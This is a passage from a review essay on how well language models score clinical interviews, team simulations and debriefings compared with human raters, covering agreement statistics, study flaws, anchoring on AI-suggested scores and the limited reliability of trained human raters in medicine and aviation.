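| Video rater A | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.111 |
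| Video rater B | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.145 |
| Video rater C | 0.825 | 0.744 | 0.128 |
| Video rater D | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.126 |

Among the six sources, the model ranked third on correlation, second on ICC and first on error. It worked only from the transcripts, while the human raters could also hear voices and see faces.

The comparison somewhat favours the model, however, because Hasan and colleagues appear to have used the same ratings to choose the model and to compare it with people. Some of the ten configurations they tried will have scored well partly by luck, so the best one's score is likely to overstate how good it is. The advantage is probably modest. The ten configurations had an average correlation of 0.74 and an average error of 0.127, so a typical one would still have ranked third of the six sources on error. But a fair test needs conversations that weren't used to choose the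 model.

The model was also compared with an average of five human sources, while each human source was compared with an average of only four, which is a slightly less reliable standard. Against the four video raters alone, the model's ICC falls to 0.702, which is still higher than the 0.633 for the actors who played the patients, measured against the same raters.

The researchers also rescaled each rater's scores using that rater's own lowest and highest scores. This removes much of the difference between strict and lenient raters, so the ICC provides little evidence about whether the model's original scores would put the same people above a fixed pass mark.

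The chosen model agreed only weakly with the human raters on Be Explicit. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for Empower and 0.67 for Empathize, and none of the ten configurations exceeded 0.60 on Be Explicit. This is surprising because a transcript ought to show whether a doctor gave the news clearly. Hasan and colleagues do not know the reason. In the original trial, human scores varied least on this skill, which would lower the correlation even if the model were equally accurate on all three. But the model's average error was also largest on this skill, at 0.17, so the low variation can't be the whole explanation.

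The researchers then used the model to score 59 clinicians and students, who each had two conversations with simulated patients. The average score rose from 0.403 in the first conversation to 0.471 in the second, with no significant change in explicitness. There was no comparison group, so the rise may come from familiarity with the system. These conversations also differed from the ones used to check the model, which came from the earlier trial and involved human actors and three cancer cases. SOPHIE 2.0 uses software patients and covers fields as different as dentistry and newborn care. Nobody has shown that the ICC of 0.746 holds for these conversations.

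### Other interviews and examinations

In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*, Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues (2026) looked at consistency and time as well as agreement. Two medical students, three first-year residents and two senior doctors each interviewed a simulated patient, a 27-year-old man with leg weakness. GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro scored each of the seven transcripts five times, and five doctors scored each one once, on 25 items worth up to 5 points each. The average totals out of 125 were almost the same: 53.7 from the doctors, 52.1 from GPT-o1 Pro and 53.2 from GPT-5 Pro. A doctor took about ten minutes per transcript, GPT-o1 Pro just over four and GPT-5 Pro just over three.

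The reported correlations with the doctors' scores are high, at 0.90 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.87 for GPT-5 Pro. But the researchers calculated them across the 25 items, not across the seven people. The models and the doctors therefore tended to give high marks on the same items, which a model could do without being able to tell a good interviewer from a poor one. The correlations across people, calculated from their published totals, are 0.92 and 0.83, so the models did separate these seven people fairly well. With so few people, though, these correlations are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from about 0.2 to 0.97. GPT-5 Pro gave one senior doctor 9 points more than the human raters did, and the other senior doctor 7 points fewer.

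Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the models were more reliable than the doctors, reporting an ICC of 0.77 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.82 for GPT-5 Pro, against 0.38 for the doctors. But the models' ICCs measure how closely each model agreed with itself, while the doctors' ICC measures how closely five different people agreed with each other. A model could agree with itself perfectly and still make the same mistakes every time. A fair comparison of consistency would need doctors who scored the same transcript twice.

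If a school uses one model to score every trainee, nobody loses marks because they got a strict examiner. But trainees are all exposed to the same errors, and there is no second examiner whose scores might reveal them.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) had far more data, with 1,001 answers from applicants to university healthcare courses. In a multiple mini-interview, applicants say how they would respond to a series of short scenarios, such as a grieving friend who has left a gathering in anger. Human assessors had scored each answer from 1 to 7 on nine criteria for qualities such as empathy.

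The researchers began with a single prompt for all nine criteria. On the question about the friend, the model's quadratic weighted kappa with the assessors was 0.22 without examples and 0.36 with three scored examples (one weak, one average and one strong). They then used one prompt to remove filler from the transcript and nine others to score one criterion each, with three examples chosen for that criterion. Kappa rose to 0.53.

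With this method, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached an average kappa of 0.62 across four questions, while DeepSeek's reasoning model reached 0.47 and GPT-5 0.43. The researchers had developed the prompts on an earlier Llama model, which may have disadvantaged the non-Llama models. They call the best result comparable to human experts, but the human figures they report alongside their method's results (0.62 and 0.53) are for school essays, not these interviews.

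Their experiments also show how much a model's standard depends on the examples someone chooses for the prompt, even if the model applies the same standard to every applicant. The models tended to score too high. Using only strong examples made this worse, and with four or more examples, the scores moved towards the last example's score.

Simple questions can produce much better agreement. For *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) recorded medical students practising for a clinical examination made up of short scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, completed a checklist for each recording, with items such as whether the student had asked about allergies. The ICC between its scores and those of human evaluators was only 0.41 across all 67 recordings from 14 scenarios, but it was 0.85 for scenarios in which the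 student talked only to a patient and had no documents to interpret.

That figure is impressive for such a modest model, but the evidence for it is thin. The evaluators were students too, the model scored each recording only once, and Bonzi and colleagues do not report how many of the 67 recordings belong to the easier group.

### From an interview to a team

Nearly all this evidence comes from conversations between two people or from one person answering a question. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) tests whether scoring learned on some topics carries over to another. Its topics range from tick bites to parent-teacher meetings, but each conversation still has only one student and one simulated partner.

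The French result suggests that going from scoring individuals to scoring teams may be difficult. The scenarios that lowered the ICC to 0.41 involved documents, or people other than the patient, though the published figures don't show which of these lowered it. In the mini-interviews, all four models agreed least with the assessors on the scenario with the most characters, a public dispute involving a vulnerable person, an impatient employee and other customers. Huynh and colleagues think the models may be weak at judging complex social situations. But Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on a scenario about conflict within a team, so the number of characters can't be the whole explanation. The applicants were also only describing what they would do, whereas in a real team several people act at once and the rater has to work out how their actions fit together.

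Shared responsibility makes this harder. A student who interviews a patient and never asks about allergies has failed that item. In an operating theatre, the nurse may have checked before the surgeon arrived, so the surgeon has no reason to ask. In the invented gallbladder operation, the anaesthetist's question about blood loss counts against the surgeon but is good work by the anaesthetist. For the team, it may show that members notice each other's omissions. The same line of the transcript could therefore support a high or low score, depending on whom the rubric assesses.

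A transcript is also a poorer record of a team than of an interview. In an interview, two people mostly take turns, so overlapping talk causes fewer errors. SOPHIE 2.0 could do well from the words alone because discussing a serious illness is mostly talking. An experienced resuscitation team may work well with few words, which can look like poor communication in a transcript.

Supporters can reply that models no longer have to rely on transcripts, because some can process video. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* reports an early attempt, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored two non-verbal items from recordings of medical interviews. Its agreement with experts was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.47 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). But that model dates from 2024, and the camera often showed only one speaker at a time, so the result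 is weak evidence of what newer models could do with better recordings.

*CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to favourable evidence on groups. GPT-4.1 rated ten small-group discussions on seven aspects of collaboration, each from 0 to 100, and two or three education researchers rated the same discussions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.637 among the humans and 0.639 with the model included, so the model agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other.

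But these figures pool all seven aspects, which makes agreement look better than it was. Raters generally gave lower scores for handling conflict than for the emotional climate, and this shared pattern raises alpha even if they disagree about which groups were better. Within single aspects, alpha among the humans averaged only 0.37, ranging from 0.73 for conflict to −0.09 for how well the members' working styles suited each other.

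The model also gave few extreme scores. On working styles, its scores had a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with 11.4 for the human scores. A rater who scores near the middle will seldom differ much from other raters, but may miss a group in serious trouble.

Švábenský and colleagues also tested models on teams, but the models scored the emails each team wrote during the exercise. GPT-4o's scores often differed from the instructors' scores, while GPT-5.2 had a considerably lower error. The emails gave each team's answer but not how the members reached it. The members discussed the problem around a table in their own language, and the study did not cover those discussions.

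The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 supports the hope that better models will close the remaining gap. The SOPHIE 2.0 results support it less, because scores from the older GPT-4.1 correlated slightly better with the human ratings than those from GPT-5.4 (0.774 against 0.759).

### Simulated teammates

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* by replacing the other team members with software. They use "durable skills" to mean abilities such as collaboration, creativity and critical thinking. In Vantage, a system developed at Google, one person works on a task with AI teammates by typing or speaking to them.

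In the collaboration test, a single model, the "Executive LLM", writes the lines for all three teammates. It has the scoring rubric and steers the conversation towards situations that reveal the skill being assessed. To assess conflict resolution, for example, it can make one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the candidate has shown how they deal with it.

The argument for using simulated teammates is that human ones make an assessment uneven. A candidate in an easy-going group may never have a conflict to resolve, while one with a difficult colleague may look worse at teamwork than they are. Medical schools deal with the same problem by hiring actors to play patients, but this is too expensive for most other uses. Simulated teammates are cheaper and can adapt to the candidate, as some computerised tests do by giving harder questions to people who answer well.

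Globerson and colleagues tested the idea with 188 people aged 18 to 25, who had 373 usable conversations of about half an hour. In some, the Executive LLM steered the conversation towards either conflict resolution or project management. In others, separate models played the teammates without steering. Of the conversations steered towards conflict resolution, 85% contained enough evidence to rate that skill. For project management, the figure was 92%. Both were significantly higher than without steering. Telling participants to pay attention to the skill made no significant difference.

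Another model, Gemini 3.0, rated each of the participant's contributions 20 times. If even one run found no evidence of the skill, the contribution got no score. Otherwise, it got the most common score across the runs. A regression then turned these scores into a score for the conversation. The two human experts agreed moderately, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.64, and the model agreed with them about as well. The regression was fitted to these experts' ratings of other conversations, an advantage that a model with only a written rubric doesn't have.

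Scores become more comparable because every candidate faces similar demands. The software can always identify which teammate is speaking, and because the candidate is the only human, there is no doubt whose skill the score describes.

But Vantage no longer measures how a team works together. Four nurses could all do well with simulated colleagues and still work badly with each other. The tasks, a debate and a science project, involve no patient or equipment, and the participants knew that their teammates were AI. Globerson and colleagues accept that they are giving up some authenticity. A good leader may prevent a quarrel by settling everyone's role at the start, but the Executive LLM can steer the conversation into one anyway. The rubric rewards people who notice a disagreement early, but because of this steering, the test can't show whether their early action would have prevented a quarrel.

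It is also unclear whether people who score well in Vantage work well with human colleagues. Globerson and colleagues consider it largely impractical to collect reports from managers or teachers, because of time and privacy problems. Instead, they told Gemini to play candidates at a particular skill level and checked how closely the scores matched that level. The scores matched more closely with steering. But this only shows that the system can detect differences that a model acts out from the rubric, and people may differ in other ways. A hospital could run a more direct test by having staff take the assessment and then work through a simulated emergency with real colleagues.

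## The view that models should prepare evidence for a human assessor

Many people who teach with simulations want models only to pick out the moments that matter in a transcript. A person who saw the exercise would then decide what those moments mean and what score they deserve.

One argument for this is that instructors have too much to do. Echeverria, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TeamVision* that during the exercise instructors watch several people, compare what they see with the learning objectives and sometimes run the equipment too. The debriefing starts soon afterwards, so they rely on memory and a few notes. In the invented gallbladder operation, an instructor busy lowering the simulated blood pressure could easily miss the nurse's offer to get the open set ready, whereas a model would process that line of the transcript like any other.

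The instructor, however, knows things that the transcript leaves out, such as what the surgeon was doing during the 17 seconds of silence. They can also take responsibility for the score, and the law requires human oversight for some high-stakes decisions. Stocks, Place and colleagues (2026), in *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing*, describe this arrangement as software taking over some of the analysis while the human keeps "interpretative authority". They add that many instructors enjoy debriefing conversations with learners and might not want to give them up even if software did them better.

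Some evidence suggests that better information improves debriefings. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education* (Alnazawi and Almarhabi, 2026) cites a randomised trial with simulated cardiac arrests in children. Debriefings that used data on resuscitation quality improved several measures of that quality more than ordinary debriefings did, but they didn't make teams faster at giving critical treatment. The data were physical measurements, however, not a model's interpretation of a conversation.

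### The Zurich study

The most detailed test of model-written evidence is *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, which David Tscholl and colleagues at University Hospital Zurich published in January 2026. The 41 participants from the anaesthesia department were 16 nurses, 17 residents and 8 senior doctors. They trained in groups of five to seven, taking turns to treat a simulated patient and to watch their colleagues. In one scenario the patient's airway suddenly collapsed after sedation, and in the other the airway was difficult to manage.

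Software called Isaac transcribed what the participants said. The researchers gave the transcripts to Isaac's analysis tool and to ChatGPT-4o, which used the same underlying model. The prompt was based on Team-FIRST, a framework of ten teamwork competencies for healthcare, including structured communication, mutual trust and a psychologically safe environment, where people feel able to speak up. For each competency, each tool had to write a summary and quote examples from the transcript. This took less than two minutes.

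Four simulation experts then wrote comments on 26 reports from nine scenarios, without knowing which tool had produced which. (Two reports per scenario would make 18, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The experts liked having the transcripts and quotations, and several thought the reports would help in a debriefing. One found the quotations appropriate but couldn't remember hearing them, because the control room had been noisy. Supporters hope models will give assessors evidence like this, which they would otherwise miss.

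They also found many kinds of fault, including quotations listed under the wrong competency. One expert expected "structured communication" to mean a routine such as ABCDE, in which the team checks airway, breathing, circulation and so on in a fixed order. The expert had heard the team do this, but the report quoted something else. Another agreed that the team had worked in a psychologically safe environment but didn't think the quotations showed it.

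Some errors also concerned speakers. One expert believed that some information in a report had come from outside the team, and wanted a way to exclude instructors. The experts asked for speakers' names, but the researchers had not collected them, to protect privacy. Labels such as "nurse" and "senior doctor" might be a reasonable compromise.

Experts had other complaints about the reports. One called the wording "very assertive", and another wondered how the AI had reached a "strange conclusion". A third noted that the reports left out the calm, controlled voice that had helped people feel safe, which a transcript of the words would not capture. One expert also wanted the reports to point out what was missing from the teamwork, such as closed-loop communication. The tools were prompted for examples of each competency, which did little to direct them towards failures.

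The researchers interviewed 27 of the participants, none of whom had seen the reports. Some thought that a computer would notice more than a person and judge more fairly. Others worried about where their data went or whether the software understood dialects. One said that people show when they are unsure, while a computer seems confident whether or not it is right. The participants wanted human experts to stay involved in the evaluation.

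All these findings are the opinions of the four experts, who also co-wrote the paper. They did not score the teams or the reports, and the paper gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell whether one quotation in five was in the wrong category or one in fifty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may sort quotations better, but they would still miss the calm voice if they received only the words.

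### Facilitators, dashboards and two reviews

Stocks and colleagues describe a similar pilot by Hong and colleagues, *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model in Simulation Debriefing* (2025). ChatGPT turned transcripts into material for the debriefing, such as summaries and suggested questions. Facilitators said this helped them focus on the learning objectives, but they also reported a moderate mental load from using it. That is a problem for a tool meant to relieve busy instructors, who have to read the output and judge its quality while planning the discussion. *Generative AI Support for Faculty During Live Simulation* reports a more encouraging pilot, in which instructors on emergency courses for new doctors said they could use an AI assistant without disrupting the scenario.

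TeamVision had a much larger trial, at Monash University in 2023, with 221 nursing students in 56 teams. Whisper transcribed the speech, a BERT classifier sorted it into the same six categories that Garces and colleagues used, and sensors recorded where each student stood and which way they faced. TeamVision did not use a large language model to judge teamwork. Teachers could then show the class up to three of four displays: how the team divided its time between patients, where each student spoke, who spoke to whom, and which kinds of communication tended to occur together.

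While designing the system, Echeverria and colleagues suggested that AI could pick out key moments automatically. The teachers liked the idea but turned it down, because the AI might be wrong and they would have no time to check. They preferred to tag moments themselves during the exercise and then call up the matching data and a 20-second video clip. The intended users therefore declined the main part of this kind of help, although they were judging the technology of 2023.

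The researchers analysed 26 of the debriefings because the other 30 teams had missing data or audio. Teachers said the displays gave the discussion more structure. One found them useful for nurses who had looked after the less urgent patients and felt they "hadn't done anything". But the system inferred who was talking to whom from where people stood and faced, so it could miss good communication between students who were far apart. For example, the display did not show that one student had talked to the doctor a lot.

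Four of the five teachers interviewed trusted the chart of priorities when it clearly matched what they had seen, and were cautious when it did not. This is sensible with an unreliable chart, but it limits what the chart can add, because it can help teachers notice what they missed only if they sometimes believe it over their own memory. The study also had no comparison group, and the five teachers had helped to design the system.

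The wider literature is small. Alnazawi and Almarhabi searched four databases for studies of AI in healthcare debriefing and found 21 distinct records, of which seven met their criteria. Most were small studies at a single institution, and they mainly measured whether the technology worked and whether people liked it. Only the Zurich study had a language model write reports on a team's performance for facilitators. Several of the others analysed the debriefing itself, and one found that new instructors talked for 56% of the time. The review doesn't include Hong and colleagues' pilot or TeamVision, which add slightly to the range of evidence but don't make it stronger.

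Stocks and colleagues sort the field into four types: tutors that measure technical performance, language models that assist a debriefer, chatbots that debrief learners directly, and systems that combine several methods. The tutors have some of the best evidence. In a randomised trial of simulated surgery, learners with an AI tutor improved their technical performance more than learners taught remotely by experts. But that tutor measured how instruments moved, and teamwork has no equally direct measure.

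In *Comparing AI-Driven Meta-Debriefing Against Clinical Human Experts in Simulation*, a Mayo Clinic study, Cheng, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) applied the method to instructors. A model and two human raters scored 29 debriefings from audio transcripts, and the model's total score was 2.22 points lower on average. The researchers call the scores comparable, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.05 points lower, beyond the 2.80 they had set in advance as the largest acceptable shortfall. The model clearly scored the debriefers' approach and their engagement of learners too harshly, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty with emotional nuance. The Zurich experts had noticed a similar gap.

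### Whether people correct a wrong score

Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person notices when the model is wrong. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Professor Rigissa Megalokonomou calls "a human will check the AI's work" the standard reassurance about AI. She and two co-authors tested this claim on school marking.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. For some teachers four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, while for others only one was right and the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was always three points off. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The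 table shows the average distance between these marks and the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. The averages differed by 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. The supposed source made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

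The errors that remained are more worrying than the effect of the label. Teachers started with a mark three points off and, on average, reduced the error by only 36% to 54%, even though they had a list of the right answers. They left the most error when the starting mark was too lenient, and Huynh and colleagues found that models scoring interviews tended to be lenient.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that the teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion, which pulled their marks towards it. But no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how strong this pull was. Some teachers may have been generous to a weak student anyway. In their comments, several said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark.

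The effect of the AI label in the harsh case was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that staff who are comfortable with technology are better at catching its errors. The reason for the effect is also unclear. The paper attributes most of it to the AI seeming more competent, yet also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

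Teamwork ratings have no answer key, so a wrong score is harder to spot and easier to justify. The gallbladder transcript can support either a 2 or a 3 for exchanging information, so an instructor could justify accepting whichever the model suggested. But an instructor who watched the operation may have a firmer opinion than a teacher reading a stranger's exercise.

People can also ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if they were independent. An instructor could similarly remember a remark, see it quoted in a model's report, and count it as two pieces of evidence.

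People can undervalue a model and still rely on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. An instructor might likewise distrust a report and still look less carefully for anything it left out.

Following a model is a good idea when it is usually right. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes teachers who sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, such as remembering or applying. The model was right 95% of the time, and the teachers became more accurate by following it. Models that judge teamwork are often far less reliable. In the study by Obuseh and colleagues, for example, an instructor would have had to overrule Llama 3.1 on two out of every three exchanges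 it flagged as weak.

A simple safeguard is to warn assessors that the model makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in a classification task. Of those warned, 93% said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with the favourable opinions from Zurich and Monash, because participants who accepted the biased advice more readily, and so made more errors, also tended to find it more helpful (a correlation of 0.43).

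### Who judges first

The risk of anchoring depends partly on when the assessor sees the model's work and whether that work includes a score. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests a score, then the instructor decides | Saves the most time | The suggestion may pull the instructor's score towards it |
| The model supplies evidence without a score, then the instructor scores | Gives the instructor no number to copy | The choice of quotations can still steer the score |
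| The instructor scores, then sees the model's work and may revise | Keeps a record of the instructor's own judgement | Saves no scoring time, and the instructor may defend the first score |
| Both score separately, and a second person reviews large disagreements | Neither influences the other | Needs another person, and misses errors that both make |

Recording the instructor's score first makes the model's influence visible. Suppose the instructor gives the surgeon a 3 for exchanging information, then reads the model's evidence and changes the score to a 2. The school can ask why. Over many trainees, it can count how often scores change and in which direction, and have other experts check whether the changes were improvements. If the instructor sees the model's 2 first and agrees, nobody can tell whether they would have given a 2 anyway.

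But an instructor who has already committed to a score may be reluctant to change it. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people responded weakly to AI largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. An instructor who scores first also can't use the model's evidence to save time on that score, and saving time is part of the reason for having the evidence.

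Leaving out the score is a compromise that suits debriefing, which needs examples more than numbers, but the model still influences the assessment. A report with three quotations of poor communication and none of good communication amounts to a low score. The prompt can also slant the material. ChatCME's *Simulation Curricula Finally Specify the Five Moves* recounts a discussion of a pilot in which a model wrote outlines for debriefings. One outline seemed to stick to a rule in the prompt even though the learners had already reached the right conclusion. The opening screen may matter too. In ten of the 26 TeamVision debriefings, teachers used only the default view, a summary of the whole exercise. A partial remedy is to ask the model for the best evidence on both sides of each element, so that the instructor at least has to choose between them.

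If the instructor scores first, the model should not see the result, because models can be anchored too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models graded work from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving the score from an earlier round. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, regardless of the work's quality, but it still affected the models' grades. The note also included an attempt number, which may explain part of the effect.

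Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements among people who rate teams, but researchers could adapt the design of *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). Participants in that study wrote essays with access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all, and with either enough time or too little. A version for instructors would need recordings scored by an expert panel, including some that the model got wrong. It would also need a group that never saw the model's work, which the Greek experiment lacked.

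Schools that can't afford to have a human check every score could use disagreement between models to choose which ones to check. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tests this on physics marking, where several models mark each answer and a human reviews those on which they differ most. The study concludes that AI is better suited to assisting or auditing human markers than to marking alone. Its estimate of how much error the reviews would catch assumes that the human marks each of those answers correctly, which the Greek teachers often failed to do even when they had the right answers.

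## How far human ratings can serve as the standard

When a model and an instructor give a team different scores, either of them may be wrong. Trained people often disagree about teamwork too, but that doesn't show that the model is right. Researchers can use studies of human raters to estimate how much even a perfect model would disagree with human ratings, and so how much of a poor result could be due to the ratings themselves.

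### How closely trained people agree

*The reliability and usability of the Anesthesiologists’ Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) system* (Zwaan, Tjon Soei Len and colleagues, 2016) reports ratings made under unusually good conditions. Thirty anaesthetists, 20 of them still in training, each led two simulated resuscitations, and two raters scored all 60 videos. The raters had practised with experts, agreed on examples of good and poor behaviour for this scenario, and usually watched each video three times. The ICC was 0.683 for the total score. For the 15 elements, it ranged from 0.371 for assessing capabilities to 0.670 for providing and maintaining standards.

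These figures describe the average of two raters. For one rater, the standard conversion gives about 0.52 for the total and between 0.23 and 0.50 for the elements. An instructor who sees an exercise only once, while also running it, may well do worse.

Changes in performance were even harder to measure. Each anaesthetist did one scenario in quiet conditions and one with background noise and a family member in the room. Both raters gave lower totals with the distractions, but one rater's fell by 5.3 points and the other's by 2.5. The ICC for this change was 0.50 for the total score and only 0.07 for team working, so the ratings were almost no help in identifying whose teamwork had suffered most.

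The Dutch instructors who scored resuscitations with TEAM had no training in the scale and watched live from different parts of the room. The reliability of a single instructor's scores was still a little over 0.5. Marynen and colleagues suggest that one or two instructors may be enough for feedback, but recommend averaging three instructors' scores for assessment or research.

Other results are much worse. In *Assessing Team Performance in a Longitudinal Neonatal Resuscitation Simulation Training Program* (Soghikian, Chipman and colleagues, 2024), three people with over ten years' experience of simulation training scored ten videos of rural hospital teams reviving a simulated newborn. They used four published scales and stopped twice to discuss how to apply them. For a single rater, the ICC was 0.55 on the Mayo High Performance Teamwork Scale, 0.21 on the Team Performance Observation Tool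 (TPOT), 0.07 on the Clinical Teamwork Scale and −0.08 on TEAM. The raters considered the Mayo scale the least complete of the four, so the most reliable scale may have left out part of what they thought mattered.

In *Assessing Team Performance*, Rider, Williams and colleagues (2024) had two emergency doctors score 18 simulations in a working emergency department. The correlation between the doctors' scores was 0.46 on TPOT, 0.68 on the Ottawa scale for crisis leadership and 0.73 on TEAM. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. On TEAM's four-point scale, for instance, the doctors' average scores were 3.89 and 3.58.

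Aviation has trained raters for longer, but its results are mixed too. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator’s Inter-rater Reliability*, showed 28 airline instructors a 25-minute video of a crew and asked them to mark whether the crew performed 29 actions, which included both technical flying and crew coordination. The average correlation between instructors was only 0.38, although they matched the checklist developers' answers on 79.6% of the actions. Goldsmith and colleagues think the second figure gives the more accurate picture. But the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions, so an instructor who marked every action as performed would have matched 79.3% of the developers' answers. The form was new to the instructors, and they misunderstood some items, which probably lowered both figures.

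The instructors credited the crew with 32% of the actions it had left out and missed 17% of those it had performed. A similar tendency appeared in the test of NOTECHS with 105 instructors. O'Connor and colleagues report that on three occasions the reference rating for decision making was "not observed", but only 14% to 22% of the instructors agreed. Human ratings are therefore a doubtful standard for testing whether a model notices omissions.

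Some aviation reports give much higher figures, partly because they use a different measure. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* reports an agreement index of 0.86 for ratings of crew resource management (CRM) at a regional airline and 0.85 for technical performance, and concludes that instructors can measure both about equally consistently. The index compares the spread of raters' scores with the spread expected from random scoring. It can be high when raters all use the same narrow part of the scale, even if they disagree about which crews were better. In *Evaluation of Aircraft Pilot Team Performance*, trained evaluators reached 0.80 on this index, but the average correlation between them was 0.54.

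Raters don't always agree with themselves either. Gontar and Hoermann (2015), in *Reliability of Instructor Pilots' Non-Technical Skills Ratings*, found an average test-retest reliability of 0.6 in a small trial with two instructors. In *Psychometric evaluation of a structured assessment tool for nurse anesthetists’ non-technical skills*, 16 Swedish nurses agreed well with each other when they rated videos after a three-hour workshop. Four weeks later they rated some of the videos again, and their consistency with their earlier scores was poor to moderate.

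### Why trained raters disagree

One reason for low reliability is that the teams are too similar. In the newborn study, 25 of the 30 overall ratings on TEAM were 7 or 8 out of 10. The Clinical Teamwork Scale had an ICC of only 0.07 in that study but 0.98 in its original test, where actors deliberately played unacceptable, average and good teams. The original test used different raters, but its teams were also far easier to tell apart. Raters with an ICC near zero on similar teams might still recognize a really poor one, but their scores can't show which of the similar teams was better, so they can't be used to check whether a model ranks those teams correctly.

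Another cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the score for every skill. In the emergency department, each doctor's scores on TEAM and the Ottawa scale correlated at 0.92 or 0.94, well above the correlation between the two doctors on either scale. Some correlation between the scales is expected because they cover overlapping skills. But if both doctors had been measuring those skills accurately, they would also have agreed more with each other.

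*The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance* (Brannick, Prince and Salas, 2002) reports two trained instructors' ratings of 45 helicopter crews. On broad CRM skills such as decision making, each instructor's ratings were consistent across items, but the two instructors agreed poorly, a pattern that also fits a halo effect. They agreed well on specific behaviour, such as whether a crew kept out of icing conditions, and on how well it handled the icing problem overall. Tying ratings to a particular event seems to improve agreement, and a rubric for a model could do this too.

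Raters may also combine the same observations differently. In *Development of a CRM Skills Measurement Method Including Threat and Error Management* (Iijima, Tsuda and Noda, 2011), four airline captains rated recorded simulator flights. When a crew monitored the aircraft well at one moment and badly at another, one captain might average the two while another scored only one. The captains could also attribute the same problem to different skills, with one lowering the score for assertion and another the score for leadership.

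The captains then spent three hours discussing two of the recordings to agree on "true scores", and rated the third recording again. Their scores were no closer than before, but the discussion changed how they used the scale. One captain, who had been giving a 3 even for behaviour that wasn't visible, began leaving those items blank.

In two studies, pilots explained their ratings using a variation on the think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. The pilots watched the video in pairs and could replay it as often as they liked. Each pair had to agree on a score, so they explained their reasons to each other.

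Weber, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, showed two videos to three pairs of captains. In the first, a captain has to abandon a landing in bad weather and starts to turn the wrong way, until the first officer corrects the mistake. All three pairs noticed the wrong turn, but they rated the captain's situation awareness 1, 2 and 3 out of 5. At their airline, a single 1 meant failing. The pair that gave a 1 thought nothing could make up for a wrong turn near high ground. The pair that gave a 3 also mentioned the high ground, but thought the crew had known what to do and carried it out badly.

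In the second video, fuel is low after an abandoned landing, and the captain tries to persuade the first officer to try again before diverting to another airport. Two pairs gave the captain a 3 for situation awareness, for different reasons. One thought the crew had expected that it might have to abandon the landing. The other didn't discuss this, and thought the captain was suggesting an alternative but taking a bit too much risk. The third pair gave a 1 because it thought the crew had been taken by surprise. In each video, one pair gave the captain a pass and two gave a fail.

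In *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014) used the low-fuel scene with nine pairs, probably including the same three pairs of captains. The pairs' scores for the captain's knowledge ranged from 1 to 5. The harshest pair thought the proposal broke a clear rule about fuel reserves, while the most generous thought it was consistent with the rules. Four pairs said the discussion about diverting came too late, one said it came too early, and two said both.

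Roth and colleagues argue that such differences are reasoned and shouldn't be treated as random error. They suggest discussing them in training. That makes sense in a debriefing, but it doesn't help a captain whose job may depend on which pair of raters is watching. The differences also complicate tests of models, because a model can give the same score as an expert for quite different reasons. A matching score is therefore only weak evidence that the model scored the performance on the same basis as the expert.

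### The highest correlation a model can reach

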